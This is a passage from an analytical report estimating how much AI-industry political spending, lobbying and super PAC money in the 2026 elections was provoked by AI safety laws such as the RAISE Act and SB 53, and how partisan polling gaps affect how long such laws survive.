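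The $8.15 million also does not show that the allowance was too low. Neyman's 10 percent was for the response to an additional donation, and most of the $8.15 million was probably a response to the candidacy of Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Brown and colleagues describe Leading the Future as angered by that legislation. Testing the 10 percent would require knowing how much less the group would have spent if Bores had raised, say, $1 million less.

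As a rough check, suppose the whole $8.15 million was a response to the $19.26 million spent for Bores. That is 42 cents of opposition per dollar of support, not far above the 34 cents Neyman assumed, and at his weight of one-quarter it would cancel about 11 percent of a donation's effect. This probably overstates the response, since Leading the Future attacked first and Bores's own campaign raised money too. The weight matters more than the size of the response. If the opponents' dollars were as effective as the donors', the same 42 cents would cancel 42 percent of a donation's effect, and if the attacks won Bores votes, the allowance for opposition should have been negative.

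For the marginal donor, then, 10 percent was a defensible guess, though its sign was in doubt. Someone deciding whether to encourage Bores to run would have needed a different calculation. His candidacy gave Leading the Future a prominent target, so that calculation would have to include the group's full response and the money that allies spent in reply. But the group had raised its money to oppose candidates, and if Bores had stayed in the state assembly, it might have spent much of the $8.15 million against others who favored regulation. His candidacy may therefore have changed where the money went more than the total amount.

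A funder valuing the RAISE Act needs a third figure, the expected cost of what opponents do because the law exists, including what they do to its sponsor. This risk can lower the value of the law while raising the value of a donation to the sponsor's campaign. Suppose that a well-publicized defeat of the sponsor would lower the chance of other safety rules by 5 percentage points, that a victory would do no such damage, and that those rules are worth $500 million. With an 80 percent chance of defeat, the expected loss is $20 million, and the funder should subtract the part the law caused. Once the law has passed and the sponsor is running, a donor can only reduce that loss, by $250,000 for each percentage point added to the sponsor's chances. A percentage discount on votes can't represent the loss or the reduction.

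The harm done by Bores's defeat depends on who won. Rogelberg reports that Lasher, a co-sponsor of the RAISE Act, pledged after his victory to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation. Before the vote, Public First's Brad Carson told Brown and colleagues that his group preferred Bores but that "we win either way." A donor should have valued a Bores victory by the difference between him and his most likely rival, which was presumably smaller than the difference between him and a typical member of Congress. There was still some difference, because Neyman's case rested on Bores making AI safety his first priority.

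### Other estimates

Neyman made two further comparisons in short posts. He rated a donation to Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and was also running for Congress, at about 75 percent of the value of one to Bores, mainly because the incumbent, Nancy Pelosi, had not yet said whether she would retire. In December 2025 he rated donations to Bores as about 25 times as valuable as donations to standard AI safety charities, or about 10 times for donors who care only about preventing an AI takeover. Neither post states a separate allowance for opposition. If both comparisons start from the October estimate, the 10 percent carries over into them, even into the one for Wiener, whose opponents might have behaved quite differently.

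*Consider supporting Alex Bores* treats opposition as a reason to donate. It argues that Leading the Future wanted to destroy one safety-minded politician as a warning to the rest, and that donors should prevent this. An estimate based on this argument would count averting the threat to other rules as part of the benefit of a victory, as in the donor's calculation above.

Estimates for other causes handle backlash differently. Freitas-Groff's figures for how long referendum policies last already reflect ordinary backlash against the same policy, so anyone who uses them for D implicitly allows for it. The political costs in *Normative Implications of Political Decision-Making for Benefit-Cost Analysis* correspond roughly to C and part of B. Neyman's allowance belongs mainly in Δp. None of these works estimates q·F, the damage to other rules.

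## How much the AI industry has spent on politics since 2023

Neyman's allowance covered one super PAC in one primary. Anyone estimating a law's value has to start with everything opponents spend on AI policy, because the spending that the law provoked can't exceed that total. Most of the evidence comes from two sets of federal records. Companies and lobbying firms report their lobbying spending or income each quarter, and super PACs report their donors and expenses to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Neither set covers lobbying in state capitals, where advocates have won most of their laws.

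### Lobbying in Washington

*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report by the consumer group Public Citizen, has the longest data series. It counts the lobbyists whose federal lobbying reports mentioned AI, autonomous vehicles or data centers from 2020 to 2025. Their number stayed near 1,300 until 2022 and reached 3,570 in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The number of organizations they worked for rose from 304 in 2022 to 1,024 in 2025, but growth slowed each year. The number nearly doubled in 2023, then grew by 38 percent in 2024 and 25 percent in 2025.

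A lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a year counts as much as one who worked on nothing else. To better measure activity, Tanglis and O’Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. These pairings rose from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of them, and unions, universities and advocacy groups for the rest. But corporate clients don't necessarily oppose safety laws. Intuit, which makes tax software, had more AI lobbyists than Amazon, and many other clients were in health care, finance or defense. The report argues that this surge has throttled federal regulation, but a count of lobbyists can't establish that because it doesn't show what they asked for.

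Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* added up what outside lobbying firms earned from clients whose reports mention AI or related technologies. The total was almost $130 million in 2025 and nearly $300 million since the start of 2023. Firms earned $37.2 million in the last quarter of 2025, 38 percent more than in the same quarter of 2024.

This series overcounts by including a client's whole fee even if AI was one of ten subjects on the report, and undercounts by leaving out the reports that companies file for their own staff lobbyists. It also includes groups that want AI companies restrained. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants to protect its members' copyrights, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, and a songwriters' society paid outside firms more than Anthropic did. One lobbying executive told Bloomberg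 Government that "there is no such thing as an AI client", because every client now has some interest in AI.

Company totals are the easiest figures to find, but also the easiest to misuse, because companies don't have to divide their spending by issue. The largest technology firms also lobby on privacy, trade, digital taxes and content moderation, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that Meta tried to insert legal immunity for its industry into a Senate bill on children's online safety. Part of Meta's total paid for such lobbying, and nobody outside the company can say how much.

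The company figures below for 2024 and 2025 come mostly from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and those for 2026 from Issue One's reviews, including first-quarter figures republished by the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project. Meta's third-quarter figure comes from Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Anthropic's 2023 figure comes from the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Anthropic's 2025 figure is an upper limit, because Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) found that the company spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

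| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations reporting AI lobbying | 304 | 594 | 821 | 1,024 | – |
| Lobbyists reporting AI work | 1,332 | 2,210 | 3,101 | 3,570 | – |
| Lobbying firms' revenue from AI clients | – | about $170M for 2023 and 2024 together | (see 2023) | almost $130M | – |
| Meta, all issues | – | – | – | $26.3M | about $19.0M, January–September |
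| Nvidia, all issues | – | – | $0.6M | $4.9M | about $2.6M, January–June |
| OpenAI, all issues | – | – | – | nearly $3M | $2.2M, January–June |
| Anthropic, all issues | – | $0.2M | – | under $3.6M | about $3.6M, January–June |

Meta spends the most, but its spending has hardly changed, averaging $6.6 million a quarter in 2025 and $6.3 million a quarter in the first three quarters of 2026. Spending has grown mainly at companies that had almost no lobbyists a few years ago. In the second quarter of 2026, according to Quartz (2026), spending by five larger technology firms held steady at $21.25 million, while combined spending by OpenAI and Anthropic rose 23 percent. That increase was only about $600,000.

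POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia rose again in the third quarter, to about $7.5 million, 23 percent more than in the second quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same companies and quarter add up to $4.4 million, so the two groups evidently count differently. An estimator who compared POGO's third-quarter figure with Issue One's second-quarter figure would see a 70 percent increase, most of it due to the difference in method.

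### Super PAC money: announced, raised and spent

Leading the Future's announced total grew from $100 million at its launch to $125 million by the end of 2025, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). By April 2026 it was more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The main committee reported much less to the FEC. It raised $50.1 million in 2025, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026), and $25 million in the first quarter of 2026.

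Some of the difference may be in the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't disclose its donors. At the end of 2025, the network's leaders said they had $70 million in cash across the operation, while the three super PACs reported just under $50 million between them, according to NOTUS. That leaves about $20 million outside the super PACs. The gap between announced and reported fundraising was about $75 million at the time, and public records don't show whether the other $55 million was money the nonprofit had already spent or money donors had promised but not yet paid.

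Nearly all the disclosed money came from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in an online tracker of industry money, lists less than $1 million from everyone else. Its total of $80.8 million is about $5 million more than these gifts add up to, probably because it includes a transfer between two of the network's committees. The last large gift is dated February 11, 2026, almost nine months before the election.

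The network spent $37.3 million on 50 congressional races. Half of the money supported Republicans, 28 percent supported Democrats, and 22 percent opposed one Democrat, Alex Bores. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the network finished the cycle with just over $20 million. That leaves roughly $18 million of the disclosed gifts unaccounted for. Some of that presumably went to running costs and state races, which the congressional total omits. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports a $5 million pledge to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida and $800,000 for a candidate for governor of Kansas.

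Filings also show little about whom the network paid. According to Birnbaum (2026), the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the FEC in May 2026 that Leading the Future's two party-specific committees had put more than 90 percent of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies. The network says its tactics are legal, and the FEC lacks the quorum to rule on the complaint. For estimating total spending, this matters less than the secrecy of the nonprofit's donors, because the payments still appear in the total. But it is harder to separate spending on advertisements from spending on consultants or polls.

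Meta's own committees for state elections have raised far more than they have spent. In 2025 the company pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to two of them, according to Issue One. By June 2026, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, another tracker, found $45 million in one committee and $20 million in another, both dormant. All of the $1.9 million spent by then came from two smaller Meta committees, for Texas and Illinois. More than $1.2 million of that went into Texas primaries, according to The Texas Tribune.

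Public First, the network that favors stronger rules, said in June 2026 that it had raised $80 million. Anthropic gave the network's nonprofit $20 million in February and another $20 million in late July, according to Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*. Sledge notes that the money came on the condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections. The $40 million therefore does not belong in a count of election spending, although a gift for public education can free other donors' money for campaigns.

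Some of the network's election money came from individuals. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists about $3.2 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and five of his employees. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the nonprofit also gave nearly $10 million to the Jobs and Democracy PAC in the second quarter of 2026. Citation Needed's tracker seems to leave out most of that transfer, since by late October it showed the network's super PACs spending $23.3 million but raising only $12.9 million.

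| Network | Announced | Raised, from disclosures | Spent on candidates | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | more than $140M | about $75.9M | $37.3M, federal races only | just over $20M |
| Public First | $80M by June 2026 | $12.9M, omitting most nonprofit transfers | $23.3M by late October, federal races only | about $2.1M in its super PACs at the end of June |
| Meta's committees | $65M | at least $65M | $1.9M by June, state races | at least $65M in June |

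Stan puts spending by all AI-focused committees at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future and Public First account for about $61 million of that, and the rest comes from smaller committees and Public First's final days of spending. Other published totals are about three times as large because they include money not yet spent. In June 2026, Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) counted more than $237 million raised by 17 committees, which had spent $54 million by then. Quartz reported $265 million "committed" a month later. These larger totals help in judging what the groups could do next, but the amounts spent are a better measure of what opponents have already done.

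### The retreat from contested races

The networks spent most of their money on primaries. The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) reports that they put $50.7 million into primaries and, by late October, $8.5 million into the general election. Contested general-election races had received 5 percent of their direct spending. The article also found that most of the primary money went to races whose outcome was in doubt, but the Bores race alone made up about two-fifths of it.

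Late spending raised the 5 percent somewhat. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, 31 percent of it in competitive races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis. It spent in those races only to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. By election day its committees had spent $4.8 million on her, about 8 percent of everything the two networks spent on candidates. Most of the rest of the general-election money went to safe seats.

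Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the industry had underestimated how much voters disliked data centers and feared for their jobs. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. A poll of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio found that about three-quarters would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had backed that candidate. A super PAC that wants tougher AI rules commissioned the poll, so the exact share may be unreliable, but the networks acted as if they believed it was roughly right.

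Unpopularity may be only part of the explanation. A network that supports both parties has reason to stay out of the races that decide control of Congress, because the party it opposed would hold that against it. Sledge also suggested on The Intercept's podcast that the aim may be to "buy themselves a few friends in Congress" who can stop regulation, and a member in a safe seat is likely to be a friend for longer. An estimator who treated the retreat as a fall in opposition could be mistaken. Leading the Future has $20 million in disclosed cash left for the next cycle, which is within a few million dollars of what it spent this cycle on all its races other than those involving Bores and Graham.

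### Which rules the money sought

Gross totals combine spending by opponents and supporters of safety laws. The two networks spent roughly $61 million on congressional candidates, about 62 percent of it from the side that wants lighter rules and 38 percent from the side that wants stronger ones. Committees outside Public First that backed Bores add perhaps $4 million to the stronger-rules side. The published totals don't show which side the remaining $14 million or so of the $79 million supported.

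The split between supporters and opponents of AI regulation depends heavily on the date. In an early count by Transformer, groups it labels "pro-innovation" accounted for 70 percent of the $11.7 million that AI super PACs had spent. By July, after the Bores primary, the two networks were nearly level, with $24.7 million from Leading the Future and $20.8 million from Public First, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*. The gross total had roughly quadrupled since the early count, and spending by supporters of regulation had grown faster than spending by opponents. Leading the Future then supplied most of the autumn's spending.

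Sorting the money by sponsor is cruder than it looks. According to CNBC, the two networks mainly disagree over whether a federal standard should override state laws. Even on this point, Public First's Brad Carson said that overriding state laws would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive federal approach. Leading the Future's spending is therefore a greater threat to a state law than to a national rule with the same content. The advertisements don't help sort the money either, because they seldom mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one that promoted a Republican candidate as a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to defeat China.

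The charge that Public First serves Anthropic's business interests matters little when estimating a law's value. If the money makes a safety rule more likely to pass or survive, it counts as spending by the rule's supporters, whatever Anthropic hopes to gain.

Lobbying is harder to divide between supporters and opponents of stronger AI rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia spent $4.4 million on it in the second quarter of 2026, of which Anthropic spent $1.97 million, or about 45 percent. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other subjects, according to Axios. Because Anthropic supports stronger rules, counting all three companies' lobbying as opposition would misclassify nearly half the money. Much of the rest concerns other business. A lobbyist told Bloomberg Government that clients in every sector wanted advantages in the market or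 government contracts.

Leading the Future and Meta's committees had raised about $141 million in disclosed money to support candidates friendly to the industry, and had reported spending about $39 million on candidates. These two figures give a range for opponents' election money. The $141 million omits the nonprofit's undisclosed funds, and the $39 million omits most of Leading the Future's state spending. Neither figure includes opponents' lobbying, and the amount spent on it can't be determined from the reports.

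### Reading the figures as a warning

Most of the lobbying figures would probably have risen even if no state had passed a safety law, because more companies now sell AI or depend on it. In Tanglis and O'Grady's data, the number of lobbyists who mention data centers grew fastest, from 68 in 2022 to 406 in 2025. Companies building data centers want permits and electricity, and a law about catastrophic risk would barely affect them. More lobbyists, more clients and higher fees are signs of a growing industry unless something else changes with them.

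The descriptions of lobbying in the reports are more informative than the spending totals. Lobbyists describe their work in a free-text field, which an estimator can search for the name of a bill or the word "preemption". If 20 organizations mentioned preemption in one quarter and 60 in the quarter after a state passed a safety law, that would be much better evidence of growing opposition than a 23 percent rise in three companies' budgets. Supporters of a law mention preemption too, so the estimator would have to check each organization's public position.

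Among super PACs, new donors would be a stronger warning than new spending, since so few donors have funded Leading the Future. A large gift from a first-time corporate donor soon after a law passed would suggest that the opposition was spreading. So would withdrawals from Meta's two dormant committees, especially in a state with a safety bill pending. Leading the Future opposed only one congressional candidate in the cycle. Spending against the sponsors of several other bills would be a stronger sign of hostility to regulation than spending the same amount to support friendly incumbents in safe seats.

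Election spending will fall in 2027 whatever the donors think of safety laws, because there will be no congressional midterm. Receipts that year are better compared with those of 2025, when Leading the Future's main committee raised $50.1 million in about five months. Receipts well above that would be a bad sign for safety advocates. Lower receipts would be only weakly reassuring, since the network has money left over and could raise more through its nonprofit, Build American AI. In October, a spokesperson for Public First, a rival group, said that Leading the Future was "going dark" and losing its biggest backers. Losing backers would weaken the opposition, but going dark would only make its spending harder to trace. If super PAC receipts fall while Build American AI buys more advertisements, the opposition has become less visible but not smaller. Firms that track advertising can detect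 such a shift even when the donors stay hidden.

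## How much of the spending was provoked by safety laws

Leading the Future and Meta's committees raised about $141 million in disclosed money for the 2026 elections. The backlash term for a safety law should include only the money that donors would not have given if nobody had proposed the law. If they would have given $100 million anyway, the law provoked the other $41 million, and the induced share (induced spending divided by total spending) would be 29 percent.

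Nobody can observe what the donors would have done without the law, and any estimate also depends on the scenario used for comparison. Without the RAISE Act, the donors would still have had California's SB 53 and Colorado's AI Act to worry about. A funder deciding whether to back one bill should use a scenario that lacks only that bill. Someone judging AI safety advocacy as a whole should use one with no such advocacy, and will conclude that more of the spending was provoked. A bill may also prompt donors to give sooner without giving more. If they would have made the same gift two years later, the bill has added little to their spending over a decade.

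### What the founders and donors said

The best evidence that safety laws provoked a large share of the spending is Leading the Future's choice of its first target. On November 17, 2025, four weeks after Alex Bores entered the race for Congress, the group's leaders announced that they would oppose him. They accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would handcuff the country on AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025). Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* reports that the group described its opposition as payback for his work on the RAISE Act.

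But the group had announced its $100 million almost three months before it named Bores, so the statement is better evidence of how the group chose to use the money than of why the donors gave it. The group also promised to oppose candidates across the country who "play political games" with AI. Anyone trying to frighten legislators has a reason to name a bill, regardless of the donors' motives.

In their launch press release, which Georgia CEO reprinted, the founders mentioned no bill and promised to oppose policies that unduly constrain or delay AI development. The group's leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, said their network would counter a "vast force" that wanted to slow AI down and create a patchwork of regulation, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*. SiliconANGLE adds that they wanted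 to counter "doomers", people in technology who want AI regulated before it becomes too powerful. If the founders meant what they said, they were responding to a movement and to state regulation in general.

Four people gave nearly all of the network's disclosed money, so their motives matter more than a press release. One of them, Ben Horowitz, explained his in December 2023 in *Politics and the Future* (Horowitz, 2023). He announced that his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, would for the first time support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who wanted to "choke off" important technologies, among which he named AI, cryptocurrency and biology. He also objected to regulating "math" and "FLOPs", the computing operations that some rules use to decide which AI models they cover. The firm had therefore decided to spend on elections, partly because of AI, before SB 1047 or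 any other state bill on catastrophic risk existed. But Horowitz named no sum, and the bills could still have led the firm to turn a small commitment into a large one.

Collin McCune, who runs the firm's government affairs, described its gift to Leading the Future as "aligned with" its existing plan to support AI-friendly candidates (MRC Free Speech America, 2025). Ten days after the launch, McCune complained in *The Precautionary Empire* (2025) that politicians tend to praise entrepreneurs and then propose laws that shut them out of new technologies.

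Greg Brockman of OpenAI gave another reason for spending more on politics, saying that public opinion was turning against AI, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE*. In 2025 he and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future and another $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. State safety bills explain at most a small part of the gift to MAGA Inc., so they are less likely to fully explain the gift to Leading the Future.

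Donors choose their public explanations with an audience in mind, so one who gave because of a single bill might still prefer to talk about American leadership. But Horowitz's 2023 pledge is hard to dismiss on these grounds, since he made it when there was no state bill he could have been hiding as his motive.

### Before and after the bills

Fortune (2026) dates AI companies' serious involvement in elections to 2024, when Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047. Comparing the years before and after that bill would suggest that safety bills provoked close to 100 percent of the spending, because the industry had no large election network of its own before the bill and had raised more than $140 million for one within two years of the veto. But this comparison also attributes to the bills any spending caused by other changes over the same period.

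Tanglis and O'Grady found that the number of organizations lobbying the federal government on AI nearly doubled in 2023, before SB 1047, and grew more slowly in 2024 and 2025, when states were debating and passing safety bills. Their count includes lobbying on autonomous vehicles and data centers. If safety bills were the main cause of the lobbying, growth should have sped up. This is only modest evidence against the claim that safety laws provoked a large share of the spending, since a company that wants to defeat a California bill will hire lobbyists in Sacramento, whom the federal figures don't count.

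Two events in the months before Leading the Future's launch may have triggered it. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and soon afterwards the US Senate rejected a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported the moratorium, and Stan presents the industry's election spending as a follow-up to its defeat. The order of events can't show which mattered more.

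If the moratorium's defeat triggered the spending, safety laws were still partly responsible, because they were among the rules the moratorium would have blocked. But it would also have blocked state rules on hiring, lending and much else, so companies would have wanted it even if there had been no safety laws.

The election calendar also explains some of the timing. A group that wanted to influence the November 2026 midterms had to start raising money in 2025, whatever the states were doing. The eleven months between the veto of SB 1047 and the network's launch don't show that the bill was unimportant, because Newsom vetoed it only weeks before the 2024 election, too late for a new network to influence that election much.

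### Fairshake as a model

Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by the cryptocurrency industry, gave AI donors a method that appeared to work. It raised a very large sum, attacked a few candidates who favored strict rules, and supported friendly candidates in both parties. In 2024 it spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Senate candidate in California, and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. According to an account of the Porter campaign republished by Coinlive, Fairshake's advertisements against her did not mention cryptocurrency, and its supporters did not care much about Porter herself. A person familiar with the group said it intended to do more than damage her.

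Leading the Future drew on Fairshake's people and donors as well as its method. Vlasto is a spokesman for both, and Andreessen Horowitz was one of Fairshake's largest donors. Sledge reports that Public Citizen sees a new type of corporate super PAC modeled on Fairshake. The AI industry had a proven method, an experienced team and a willing donor, so it might well have formed a network for 2026 even if no legislator had proposed a safety bill.

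The cryptocurrency industry also offers a rough comparison, because AI safety bills do not regulate it. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) reports that crypto super PACs spent $170 million on the 2026 midterms. That is more than twice the $79 million that AI committees spent on congressional races. An industry can evidently spend this much without AI safety advocates provoking it.

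The comparison with cryptocurrency establishes that spending on this scale is not unusual enough to need a special explanation. It can't show what an industry spends when no regulation threatens it, because cryptocurrency companies had their own disputes with regulators. The two cases also share a major donor, so they aren't independent.

Donors who copied Fairshake because it won may also have less reason to copy it in 2028. White found that about half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent in 2026 backed candidates who lost, and Brown won an Ohio Senate seat despite $64 million of crypto money against him. If AI donors then give less, that alone would not show that safety laws have stopped provoking them.

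### Other reasons to spend

AI companies have also grown, and larger companies have more to protect. Nvidia's federal lobbying grew about eightfold in 2025, but the government restricts exports of its chips, which gave it good reason to hire lobbyists even without any state safety law. Record companies and songwriters lobby over copyright, which gives AI companies another reason to lobby.

Chow found that voters' opposition to data centers helped shape important races in 2026. A company that wants to build data centers would have wanted sympathetic politicians in office even if SB 1047 had never existed. Data centers are a weaker explanation for the launch of Leading the Future than for later spending, because its founders talked about regulation and said little about electricity or land.

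State laws unrelated to catastrophic risk may be the largest other cause of the spending. In April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* linked Andreessen and Horowitz's latest $25 million to a growing patchwork of state rules. That patchwork includes Colorado's law on hiring and lending as well as the RAISE Act. Meta formed a California super PAC at about the same time as Leading the Future was formed, according to Particle News. But Meta also faces state bills on privacy and children's safety, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of its $65 million to laws about catastrophic risk.

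An estimator could try to isolate the effect of safety laws by comparing the companies they cover with similar companies they do not. In the second quarter of 2026, lobbying by OpenAI and Anthropic rose while lobbying by the larger technology firms held steady. This difference is weak evidence that safety laws provoked opposition. Meta, one of the larger firms, also develops advanced models and so has a stake in the laws, and Anthropic supports stronger rules, so its increase may not be opposition. Firms that the laws clearly do not cover, such as makers of tax software, differ from AI developers in so many other ways that their lobbying is not a good guide to what developers would have spent without the laws.

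### Bores, Lasher and Wiener

If safety bills provoked the spending, their sponsors should have attracted more attacks than other candidates. Leading the Future opposed only one congressional candidate, Bores, who had sponsored a safety bill. It spent 22 percent of its money for congressional races against him.

Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, had also sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supports a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser about to join OpenAI, suggested after the primary that Lasher could do the industry more harm than Bores and that Leading the Future perhaps should have backed Bores. A group worried mainly about data centers would have had more reason to attack Lasher. Leading the Future attacked Bores instead, which suggests that his leading role on the bill mattered, though he was also the candidate who had made AI safety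 his main issue.

Scott Wiener's case is harder to reconcile with the view that sponsoring a bill attracts an attack. He wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53 and ran for Congress in San Francisco in 2026, yet Leading the Future did not spend against him. His rival Saikat Chakrabarti accused an "AI super PAC" of backing Wiener as a reward for weakening his legislation, according to New India Abroad. If that money came from the industry, it rewarded a legislator who wrote a safety law, but if it came from the network that favors stronger rules, it isn't evidence of how the industry responds.

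Three candidates are too few to support a percentage. The other 78 percent of Leading the Future's congressional spending may also be related to safety laws, since supporting friendly candidates is another way to get state laws overridden. The targeting of sponsors is useful mainly as a sign of whom the donors resent, and it may become less useful even for that. A person familiar with the group's strategy told Politico in June 2026 that it was unlikely to run such a negative campaign against anyone else.

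### Failed bills, enacted laws and the movement

Spending that a campaign would provoke even if its bill failed enters the formula through B, and spending that follows enactment enters through Δh and q. When a funder is valuing one campaign, spending that the safety movement in general provokes enters through none of these terms, because it would happen without that campaign.

Most of the money committed to Leading the Future cannot be a response to the enactment of a law. Its donors had committed $100 million by August 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53 in September and Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December, though they may have expected both signatures. Axios reported that the network's announced total had risen to more than $140 million by April 2026, so the two enactments can account for about $40 million at most. Even Andreessen and Horowitz's gifts in early 2026 may have been payments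 they had already promised, because the network's disclosed receipts still came to less than the original $100 million.

Experience with other technology laws gives some reason to expect the industry to respond when a safety law passes. The reform group Issue One, in an article for Tech Policy Press, argues that the industry's spending surges whenever oversight gains momentum. It gives the example of California's landmark 2018 privacy law, after which technology companies worked to weaken similar efforts in other states. This response would count toward q, the damage to other rules, more than toward attempts to repeal the California law. Issue One campaigns against such spending and chose an example that fits its argument.

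Opposition among AI companies has not grown steadily since safety laws passed. By June 2026, OpenAI had begun to support stricter state safety measures and mandatory federal reviews of advanced models, according to Politico. Public First's Brad Carson said that pressure from his network had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. Carson had an interest in claiming credit, but OpenAI's shift shows that a company can become less hostile after safety laws pass.

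The effect of the failed SB 1047 on spending is harder to assess. The bill's opponents won in September 2024, and some of them built a larger political operation the next year. They might have done so because the bill alarmed them, but Horowitz's earlier pledge and Fairshake's victories were also reasons to expect a larger operation.

### An illustration with $140 million

Suppose, for illustration, that Leading the Future raised exactly $140 million and that an estimator wants to know how much of it SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act together provoked. The shares below are assumptions, and the last column divides the provoked amount equally among the three bills.

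| Assumed induced share | Raised anyway | Provoked by the three bills | Average per bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $126M | $14M | $4.7M |
| 40% | $84M | $56M | $18.7M |
| 80% | $28M | $112M | $37.3M |

If the three bills provoked 80 percent of the spending, the donors would have raised only $28 million without them. That is hard to believe, because they had promised in 2023 to spend on elections and had then watched Fairshake win. Andreessen and Horowitz alone gave $50 million. A share of 10 percent would mean the bills added only $14 million, which is possible if the money used against Bores would otherwise have gone to other races. The evidence fits a share between 10 and 40 percent better than one near 80, but it is too weak to rule out 50.

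The 80 percent figure would be easier to defend as an answer to the broader question of how much the donors would have given if there had been no safety movement and no state regulation of AI. The founders' talk of a "vast force" supports a high share in that case. But a funder who used the figure to value a single bill would subtract from that bill's value the cost of opposition that the whole movement had provoked.

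The estimate also depends on which spending total the estimator uses. Leading the Future spent $37.3 million on congressional races, and the same three shares of that sum are $3.7 million, $14.9 million and $29.8 million. With any total, the loss to subtract depends on how the provoked spending changes the rules, so it is not simply the amount spent.

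## Partisan gaps in polls as a warning sign

Opponents can change a rule by spending money only if they persuade officials, who are easier to persuade when their own voters see the rule as the other party's project. A new majority gains little by repealing a safety law that both parties' voters like, but if only one party's voters like it, the other party can promise repeal, and the law is at risk every time power changes hands. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office.

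This exposure can go into the formula through the reversal rate. Suppose control of the government changes once in ten years on average. If a new majority would reverse the law one time in ten, changes of power add 1 percentage point to the annual reversal rate. If the parties have split over the law and a new majority would reverse it half the time, changes of power add 5 points. In the running example, the split raises the annual rate from 3 to 7 percent and cuts the law's expected life from 8.64 years to 7.19, a loss of $29 million at $20 million a year. That loss counts as backlash only if the win or the campaign caused the split. Otherwise, the extra 4 points belong in h0.

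The danger to the existing state laws is mostly preemption by Congress, since Democrats dominate California and New York and are unlikely to lose power in either. A law can also be reversed without a partisan split. Democrats controlled Colorado's government both when it passed its AI Act in 2024 and when it replaced the act in 2026.

In the figures below, the **partisan gap** is the percentage of Democrats who gave an answer to a poll question minus the percentage of Republicans who gave the same answer. A negative gap means the answer was more common among Republicans.

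### How voters take cues from leaders

Few voters read AI bills, and on unfamiliar subjects many people adopt the position of the party they trust. Geoffrey Cohen (2003) tested this in *Party over Policy* by showing students either a generous or a strict welfare proposal. Among students who didn't know where the parties stood, liberals preferred the generous version and conservatives the strict one. Students who were told which party supported the proposal mostly followed their own party, whatever the proposal contained, and believed they had judged it on its merits.

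John Bullock (2011) found a weaker effect in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*. When he gave people both a substantial description of a policy and the parties' positions on it, the description influenced them at least as much as the positions did. Party cues are therefore likely to matter most for rules that voters know little about, which probably include most AI safety rules.

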